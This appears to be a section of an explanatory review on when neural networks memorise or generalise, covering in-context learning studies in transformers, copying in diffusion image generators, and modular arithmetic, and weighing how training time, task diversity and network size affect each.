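|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball | works out which training urns could have produced the draws and uses their proportions | uses the proportions among the draws so far, after adding one to each count |
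| Linear regression | a list of weights | averages the training tasks that fit the examples | ridge regression |
| Classification | an item with one of two labels | recalls the label stored for the item | finds the matching item in the input and copies its label |

In each setting they trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps, and saved the networks at intervals. This gave a map with training time *N* on one axis and the number of tasks *D* on the other. At each point they measured how far the network's predictions were from those of each predictor. If *d*(*h*, *G*) is the network's distance from the generalising predictor, *d*(*h*, *M*) its distance from the memorising one, and *d*(*G*, *M*) the distance between the two predictors, the relative distance is

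½ + (*d*(*h*, *G*) − *d*(*h*, *M*)) / 2*d*(*G*, *M*)

It is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor.

All three maps had the same layout. Networks trained on few tasks memorised almost immediately, while those trained on many generalised for the whole run. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised first and memorised later, which researchers call transient generalisation. Memorising therefore tended to occur with low task diversity and long training.

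### The log-odds of memorising

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the maps by treating training as a choice between two hypotheses. The network starts with a preference for the simpler predictor, and the training data gradually add evidence for whichever predictor fits them better. The log-odds of memorising are

η(*N*, *D*) = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*)^β

The symbols have the following meanings:

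- η is the natural logarithm of the odds of memorising against generalising. It is positive when memorising is more likely and zero when the two are equally likely.
- *N* is the number of training steps and *D* the number of tasks.
- Δ*L*(*D*) is the average loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorising predictor. It measures how much better memorising fits the data.
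- α describes diminishing returns. An ideal learner would gain equally from every sequence, but a network's loss falls roughly as a power of training time, so later steps add less evidence. With α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.
- γ is a constant that converts steps into evidence. It depends on the network's initial loss and on settings such as batch size.
- Δ*K*(*D*)^β is shorthand for ln 2 · (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β), where *K*_M and *K*_G are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors in bits.
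- β sets how heavily the network penalises a long description.

To estimate *K*, they wrote each predictor as a short computer program, added any data it needs, such as the list of training urns, and compressed the result. The memorising program gets longer with every task added, while the generalising program stays the same length.

The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the weight on generalising is the rest. The network's output should then be the average of the two predictors with these weights. Suppose α = 0.5, γΔ*L* = 0.1 and Δ*K*^β = 20, so that η = 0.1√*N* − 20. These numbers are only for illustration:

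| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 36,100 | 19 | −1 | 27% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 44,100 | 21 | 1 | 73% |
| 90,000 | 30 | 10 | 99.995% |

The network switches to memorising at 40,000 steps. If the complexity gap doubles to 40, the evidence has to reach 40 as well, which takes 160,000 steps. In general, the switch comes at

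*N*\* = (Δ*K*^β / γΔ*L*)^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays the switch because it makes the list longer, which raises Δ*K*, and makes the two predictors more alike, which lowers Δ*L*. The time to switch should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this for balls and urns with up to 512 tasks, using runs of up to 10 million steps, though the last two switches came later than the formula predicted. Raventós and colleagues found much slower growth, as *M*^0.47, but they measured the step at which a network is closest to ridge regression, which comes before the switch. If the two predictors become nearly identical, Δ*L* is close to zero and the switch may never happen.

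#### What the signs mean for Vaintrob's claim

The formula supports the part of the claim about diversity. A list of four urns is short, so the complexity gap is small and the network is only weakly biased towards the general rule. The same is true in modular addition when the lookup table is small enough.

Longer training and lower task diversity both favour memorisation. At intermediate diversity, a list of the training tasks is a longer description than the general rule, so a network that has trained briefly uses the rule. Only further training makes memorising worth its extra complexity.

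The effect of network size is also evidence against the claim. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers that follow attention, the networks memorised at higher task diversity. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, so the penalty on long descriptions was weaker in wider networks. A narrow network should therefore generalise, as a network with more tasks or less training does.

The shortest training runs produce no useful solution, because at the very start a network matches neither predictor. In linear regression, it may give the same average answer to every input. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude this stage because their formula would otherwise imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly.

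#### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ for each map, using 80 per cent of the points and keeping the rest for testing. The 72 maps covered different input lengths, task sizes and network widths, and each was based on 11 training runs. In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions on average (*R*² = 0.97). In classification, its predictions matched the networks' 92 per cent of the time, and for balls and urns the rank correlation was 0.97. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

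This is a very good fit for so few parameters, since fitting a separate weight at each point of a map can take over 900. It is less decisive about why networks behave this way. The test points came from the same maps as the points used for fitting, so they are easier to predict than a new setting. The researchers also fitted the formula only to predictions on the training tasks and have not yet extended it to new tasks.

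The complexity estimate is the weakest part, because a short computer program may still be hard for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification maps, networks with few tasks memorised much more readily than the estimate implied, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. Training also departed from the formula when the step size was constant, because some networks stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before reaching it. Reducing the step size during training helped, but the benefit depended on small details, such as whether the step size took 500 or 5,000 steps to reach its full value at the start.

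Wurgaft and colleagues report that Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reached a similar formula by applying singular learning theory to the same regression problem and measuring complexity by the learning coefficient. In their account too, accumulating evidence competes with a preference for simplicity. The learning coefficient is a property of a particular network, so using it avoids the problem of comparing transformers with computer programs. But they could not calculate it directly for the two predictors, so their comparison with experiments is only qualitative.

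### Whether memorising continues above the threshold

According to Raventós and colleagues, a network above the threshold only gets closer to ridge regression as it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. They trained networks on 256 and 512 regression tasks, enough for generalisation to last all 100,000 training steps, and found that the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor. The networks approached the memorising predictor faster, so the relative distance kept rising.

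Both observations can be true. Suppose the two predictors are 8 units apart, and a network starts 10 units from the generalising predictor and 12 from the memorising one. If these distances fall to 6 and 7, the network has moved closer to the generalising predictor by the distance that Raventós and colleagues measured. But the relative distance that Wurgaft and colleagues measured has risen from 0.375 to 0.438.

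The main disagreement is about what would happen in a much longer run. With 64 tasks, the distance to ridge regression fell and then rose. Extrapolating from the trend, Wurgaft and colleagues expect the same for every number of tasks they examined if training lasts long enough. Raventós and colleagues have some evidence for a lasting difference. Quadrupling the length of training did not move their threshold, and networks trained on more tasks than this ended up with weights similar to those of networks trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. It was possible to move between the two sets of weights without passing through a region of high loss, but not when the network had been trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks. However, their experiments cannot exclude a very late switch away from ridge regression.

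### Capacity or speed of learning

Neither the threshold nor the formula shows what happens inside the network. One explanation for the threshold is that, with enough tasks, the network lacks the capacity to store them all and has to generalise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that the threshold in their experiment depends instead on how quickly the network learns to memorise relative to how quickly it learns to generalise.

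They used a classification task like the one in the table above. Each input contains 100 labelled items, then an unlabelled copy of one of them. The items come from a fixed set of *K* items with random labels. The network has an attention layer, which can find the matching item and copy its label, followed by a small network of ordinary layers (a multilayer perceptron), which can store the labels. They measured memorising by leaving the matching item out of the input, and generalising by using new items. Networks memorised when *K* was well below about 10,000 and generalised when it was well above.

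In their mathematical model, the attention layer and the perceptron work independently and the network adds up their outputs. But both learn from the same errors. Let *c*(*t*) be the average probability that the perceptron gives to the wrong label at time *t*. It starts at about ½ and falls as the perceptron memorises, and the attention layer learns at a speed proportional to it. The attention layer succeeds only if the time it would need with no memorising is less than

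*I_K* = 2 ∫ *c*(*t*) d*t*

over the whole of training. If *c* stays at ½ for 10,000 steps and then drops to zero, *I_K* is 10,000. An attention layer that needs 8,000 steps will learn to copy labels. One that needs 12,000 never will, because by then there are no errors left to learn from.

*I_K* grew as about *K*^0.7 when Nguyen and Reddy measured it, so doubling *K* lengthens it by about 60 per cent. The time the attention layer needs does not depend on *K*, but it grows in proportion to the number of items in the input. The threshold should therefore grow as the number of items in the input to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Nguyen and Reddy trained networks on inputs of different lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41, which supports the explanation based on speed because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

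The perceptron could fully memorise sets of up to 50,000 items, five times the threshold, so capacity does not explain the threshold. Chance mattered more than capacity. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks on 9,666 items with different random seeds. Some learned to generalise fairly early and others did not within about 450,000 steps, with few in between.

A short training run can favour memorising in this model. The attention layer learns slowly at first and then succeeds abruptly, and until then all the visible progress comes from the perceptron. If training stopped just before the jump, the network would have stored some labels but would be unable to handle new items. This is what Vaintrob's claim predicts, and it also happens in modular arithmetic. With a very large set of items, though, the network would not have memorised much by then.

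The model also explains transient generalisation differently. Once the attention layer has learned to copy labels, few errors remain, so the perceptron memorises extremely slowly. Generalisation faded in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments only when they regularised the attention layer more heavily than the perceptron. Wurgaft and colleagues saw it fade without this difference in regularisation. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may set the threshold in other networks.

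### Separate circuits and a second threshold

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that speed and capacity each set a threshold. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from *K* Markov chains. Each chain moves at random between ten states, and the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current one.

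A rough way to do this is to count how often each state has appeared in the sequence. A more accurate way is to count what has followed the current state. Both methods work for chains that the network has never met. The network can also use the sequence to identify which of the *K* training chains produced it, and then use the stored probabilities for that chain. The order in which these solutions appear depends on *K*:

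| Training chains | Early in training | Later | After very long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than about 94 | rough general rule | memorising | memorising |
| about 94 to 7,000 | rough general rule | accurate general rule | memorising |
| more than about 7,000 | rough general rule | accurate general rule | accurate general rule (extrapolated) |

In this table, networks never start by memorising. After a short training run on few chains, they have learned a simple rule that applies to any chain but ignores most of the structure. Similarly, in the grammar experiments, brief training produced a simple word-order rule and too little variety produced memorising.

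Gibson and colleagues traced the accurate rule and the memorising solution to different circuits. The rule uses an induction head, the copying mechanism that was damaged by repeated training text in language models. It finds earlier appearances of the current state and averages what followed them. The memorising circuit converts each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the sequence. This average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and the last layers use it to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted as if the sequence came from the second chain.

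The two circuits do not correspond perfectly to rules and memory. A reduced model with only the second circuit also generalised if it trained on enough chains and its task vector was large enough. The same mechanism can store particular chains or compute with the statistics of any chain, depending on the training data.

#### The first threshold

Near the threshold of about 94 chains, the network's solution depends on which circuit forms first. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while the accurate rule takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the induction head without changing the network's design, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the last layers the chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. Capacity cannot explain the doubling, since the network could store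 as much as before.

#### The second threshold

Between the two thresholds, generalisation is temporary. How long it lasted grew with the number of chains, *K*, approximately as 1/(7,000 − *K*)². By this estimate, it would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and a hundred times as long with 6,400. Above 7,000 chains, it should last indefinitely.

The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to four runs for each number of chains. A second estimate, based on the falling share of chains that the networks memorised, gave about 5,000. Training loss was still declining slowly in the longest runs, so Gibson and colleagues could not observe directly that a network above the threshold never memorises. If they are right, further training eventually makes networks below the second threshold memorise, but not those above it, so the disagreement between Raventós and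 Wurgaft depends on which side a network is on.

The second threshold does seem to depend on capacity. In the reduced model, it rose approximately exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to the size needed to hold a chain's full table of probabilities. Removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, whereas adding a layer to the part that builds task vectors made almost no difference. The networks could tell the chains apart more easily than they could store each chain's probabilities. A smaller network therefore needs fewer tasks to reach lasting generalisation, provided it is still large enough to learn the rule.

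## Image generators, where longer training brings memorisation

In the regression and Markov-chain experiments, networks trained on few tasks moved towards memorising as training went on. Image generators also move towards memorising individual images, and researchers have measured how long this takes. These measurements are the clearest evidence against the idea that short training favours memorising.

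Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the computer adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To produce a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time.

### The exact solution can only copy

Suppose *y* is one of *n* training images with noise of standard deviation σ added. The guess at the clean image with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training images, in which image *xᵢ* has a weight proportional to

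exp(−‖*y* − *xᵢ*‖² / 2σ²)

The memorising predictor for regression tasks used weights of the same form. For example, if the training set contains two single-pixel images with values 0 and 1, and the noisy pixel is 0.6, the best guess is 0.52 when σ is 1, a blend of the two. When σ is 0.1, the best guess is 0.99995, almost exactly the nearer training image. As the noise shrinks, the weight on the nearest training image approaches 1, so a network that minimised its loss exactly would turn any noise into one of its training images.

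A classifier can memorise wrong labels and still do well on new photographs, but a generator that has fully memorised its data produces nothing new. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore define generalisation in these models as producing images that are both new and faithful to the real distribution. The second condition is needed because a model that outputs pure noise would meet the first.

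### When copying begins

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. The main network had 4 million parameters. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

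Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps for every training image. A network trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at step 190,000, but 47 per cent of its images were copies by step 1.62 million. Between the two times is a window in which the network makes good new images, and it widens quickly with more data:

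| Training images | Good new images from step | Copying from step | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,900,000 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training images makes the window 14.5 times as long, because it starts at the same point but ends after ten times as much training. Above some number of images, which depends on the network, copying should never begin, because the network lacks the capacity to store them all. Gibson and colleagues inferred a similar limit for Markov chains.

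In these experiments, copying depends on the number of training steps divided by the number of distinct images. Halving the number of distinct images brings a network as close to copying as doubling the number of steps. Low diversity therefore resembles long training, whereas Vaintrob's parenthesis groups it with short training.

#### Steps or showings

When Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 images, using the whole set at every step, the networks with more images saw each one more times before copying began. Each image appeared once per step, and copying began after a number of steps proportional to the number of images. Training with batches of 512 could not reveal this difference, because 300 steps per training image means that the network has processed each image about 154,000 times when copying begins, however many images there are.

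The evidence on this point conflicts. Marion and Wu varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and found that copying began after proportionally fewer steps when batches were larger, as expected if copying depends on how many times each image is shown. The two studies used different optimisers and ranges of batch size, and neither explains the discrepancy. Both found that, at a fixed batch size, the time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of images.

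### A map of sample size and training time

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently reached the same result with much larger networks. They trained models of about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. Again, the training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. By the end of training, after 262,144 steps, copies made up 1 per cent of the output for the largest set and 100 per cent for the smaller ones. When they stopped training the model on 16,384 images as copying was about to begin, it produced no copies, and its images were the closest they had been to the real distribution at any point in training.

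Favero and colleagues used the rule to predict, from runs on at most 2,048 images, when memorisation would begin for 16,384 images, with an error of 12 per cent. They also found the rule when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and when they trained a diffusion model on text.

In another experiment, two models trained on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common generated faces from the same starting noise. Early in training, their faces were nearly identical. Once the models began copying training images, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces became more like those in its own training set.

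They used strings generated by an artificial grammar with several levels of rules to see what a network learns before it copies. Learning the rules up to level *l* takes roughly *v* · *m*^(*l*+1) examples, where *v* is the number of symbols and *m* is the number of ways to expand each one. With *v* = 16 and *m* = 3, that is 144 examples for the first level, 432 for the second, 1,296 for the third and 11,664 for the fifth. A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the first two levels, as the formula predicts, but got the two deepest levels right only when it started copying whole strings.

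Their map of sample size against training time has three regions. With little training, the network follows only the shallow rules (partial generalisation). With more training and enough examples, it reaches full generalisation. Copying begins once training time passes a threshold proportional to sample size. If there are too few examples, the network goes straight from partial generalisation to copying. A short run on a small data set therefore produces strings that are locally correct but globally wrong, rather than copies.

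### Why copying takes so long

Bonnaire and colleagues explained the two times with a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Only the second layer learns, so training proceeds independently along separate directions, as in linear regression, and weaker directions take longer to learn. They calculated the directions' strengths for random data and found two distinct groups. The strong directions describe the distribution as a whole, and the time to learn them does not depend on the number of training examples. The weak directions produce the overfitting, and the time to learn them grows in proportion to the number of examples.

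Favero and colleagues give a more intuitive version. To copy an image, the network has to learn a pull towards it that acts only very close to that image. Each image makes up 1/*n* of the data, so the strength of this pull is proportional to 1/*n* and the time needed to learn it is proportional to *n*. The same is true of a feature unique to one example in linear regression. Their argument gives a lower limit on how long training takes to produce copying, and it assumes a fixed kernel, which roughly means that the network's features do not change during training. They found the same proportionality in small networks whose features did change.

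The same group as the first study returned to the question in Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*. A diffusion model usually meets each image many times, with different noise each time. Let *m* now be the number of noisy versions of each image and *d* the number of pixels. When *n* is much larger than *d*, the general directions have strengths proportional to *nm*/*d* and the memorising ones have strengths proportional to *m*. Learning a direction takes a time of about

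*nm* / (*d* × strength)

which gives a constant for the general directions and *n*/*d* for the memorising ones. With a single noisy version of each image, the separate group of memorising directions does not exist. Repetition therefore creates the possibility of copying, even if the number of repeats does not set the time at which it begins.

In this theory, choosing a training time is equivalent to choosing a cutoff and leaving out every direction weaker than it. To test whether the weak directions cause copying, Urfin and colleagues penalised only those directions in an ordinary image network, and this suppressed memorisation. Their result strongly supports the premise that a short run limits what a network can learn, but here a short run leaves out the directions that cause memorisation.

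### Duplicated images and varied captions

Before these studies, most research on copying looked at duplicates in the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images from 100,000 captions written by real users. They compared these images with about 400 million others, roughly 40 per cent of the model's training data. About 1,200 of the generated images were similar enough to a training image to be likely copies, although some were false matches between simple textures.

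They then fine-tuned the model on smaller sets, and it generally copied more the longer it trained. They remarked that longer training shows the model each image more often and "may mimic the impacts of duplication". The later theory suggests why. An image that appears ten times has ten times the weight of one that appears once, so by the argument above the network should learn to copy it in about a tenth of the time. Longer training brings every image closer to being copied, not just the repeated ones as duplication does.

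*From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a model trained on all of CIFAR-10, with 64 images appearing between 2 and 800 times per pass through the data and the rest once. Of 50,000 images the model generated, 16,605 were copies of a duplicated image. On the study's measure of memorisation, training images that appeared once had a median of 0.142, close to the 0.137 for images left out of training. The median was above 1 for images that appeared at least eight times. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) similarly found that a model memorised a duplicated subset while still generalising on the rest. A model can therefore have started copying some images while it is still well short of copying others.

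#### Captions as keys

Somepalli and colleagues found that the model copied its training images least when they all had the same caption. It copied more when each image had its own description, because a specific caption helps the model retrieve one image. Random words as captions led to less copying than real descriptions, so a caption helps retrieval more when it relates to the picture.

Giving one image many captions has the reverse effect, reducing copying. With 20 extra captions per image, similarity to the training data fell from 0.638 to 0.420 in a set without duplicates, and from 0.663 to 0.470 in a set with both images and captions duplicated. The score is the similarity that only the closest 5 per cent of generated images exceed. When each repeat of an image had a different caption, adding repeats even reduced copying slightly. Whether more varied captions increase or reduce copying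 thus depends on whether they vary between images or between repeats of the same image.

### Other limits on copying

Marion and Wu reviewed the competing explanations for why diffusion models do not copy more of their training data, and tested several on CIFAR-10 with networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. They consider the question largely settled for large-scale models. In their view, the training time needed for copying is proportional to the size of the data set, and nobody trains for that long on a very large data set.

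This argument is persuasive for a typical image but does not cover every case. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still produced likely copies even though its developers had removed many duplicates from the training data. Somepalli and colleagues found that the images copied without being duplicated tended to be visually simple, so they would take less capacity to store. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) are less confident than Marion and Wu. In *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, they call it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise at all.

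The size of each training step is another possible cause. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature *s*, a step of size *η* multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *ηs*. With *η* = 0.1 and *s* = 5, the distance halves at each step. With *s* = 30, it doubles and changes sign, so training cannot settle there. The loss is usually very sharply curved around the copying solution, so large steps should keep the network away from it. In Marion and Wu's experiments, larger steps improved the best images and made copying begin later than the faster training would suggest. But this benefit appeared during training, while the theory describes only where training ends.

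The loss may also help prevent memorisation. Several theoretical papers in the review argue that a model trained to remove noise learns the general shape of the data more easily than the exact location of the examples. These explanations are compatible with early stopping, and Marion and Wu note that researchers understand little about how they interact.

A run that stops before copying begins may still stop when image quality has temporarily dropped. In a typical run of their experiments, quality improved, got worse and improved again. This happened whether they compared the generated images with the training set or the test set, so it isn't ordinary overfitting. They could not explain the pattern and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

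#### Network size

Larger networks start copying their training data sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width of the network halved both the time it took to generate good images and the time it took to start copying. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports a larger difference on artificial data. A network of width 4,096 had memorised more than 95 per cent by epoch 4,000, while one of width 256 had barely reached 10 per cent after 100,000 epochs. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), larger networks also need more training images before they stop copying.

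Small network size and short training have similar effects in image generators, as Vaintrob expected, but both prevent memorisation. Low data diversity, however, encourages it.

#### The number of examples in a linear model

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, left training time out and calculated the effect of the number of examples alone. Their model measures how the pixels vary together in *n* examples and generates new data with the same pattern of variation. If there are far fewer examples than pixels, each output is essentially a random mixture of the examples plus some noise. Its similarity to any one of them is typically about 1/√*n*, and its similarity to the closest is about

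√(2 ln *n* / (*n*(1 + σ²)))

where σ² is now the amount of regularisation and 1 would be an exact copy. Without regularisation, this is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000.

A model can stop copying its training examples before it has learned the distribution. Two such models trained on separate data give similar outputs from the same noise only when the number of examples is comparable to the number of pixels. Even then, both may have missed the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is 1.5 times the variance in the others, the model starts to detect it only when there are four times as many examples as pixels. At that ratio, the formula for two unregularised models already gives a similarity of over 0.9.

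The theory covers only linear models, but Maillard and Goldt found the same distinction in networks trained on real images. The distinction weakens one piece of evidence from Favero and colleagues, because two models that produce nearly identical faces from separate training sets have not copied those sets but may have the same gaps in what they learned.

### Why modular arithmetic has the opposite order

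When a network learns addition modulo 113, storing one answer takes only about 6.8 bits and lowers the loss by itself, whereas the rule takes longer to learn. An uncompressed 32 × 32 grey image takes 8,192 bits at eight bits per pixel. To copy it, the network must also turn every slightly noisy version of it back into the original, and it must do this separately for each training image. The general features of faces are smooth patterns that thousands of training images share, and learning even a rough version of them lowers the loss. A short run therefore learns those patterns but ends before the network finishes memorising individual images.

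Whether a model memorises or generalises first depends on the task, not on the type of model. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model was given images of two letters and had to generate an image of the letter for their sum. With one fixed image per letter, the model grokked, memorising the training pairs long before it could add new ones. Kim and colleagues found that it had learned the same kind of rule as other networks that master modular addition. The model first memorised which letter goes with which pair, a small fact that is quick to store even when the answer is an image.

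The difference matters for Vaintrob's plan to combine short training with tempering, because the plan relies on the two methods removing different circuits. In an image generator, both would remove memorising first. Gegenfurtner and colleagues provide some evidence about tempering, since they add random changes to a trained generator's weights. In a toy problem with two training points, this reduced copying, and changes that kept the loss low did less damage to the rest of the distribution than unrestricted ones. The results were less encouraging on CIFAR-10, where they changed only the first layer. Changes in the direction where the loss curved most sharply made the generator produce the same deer from three different starting noises.
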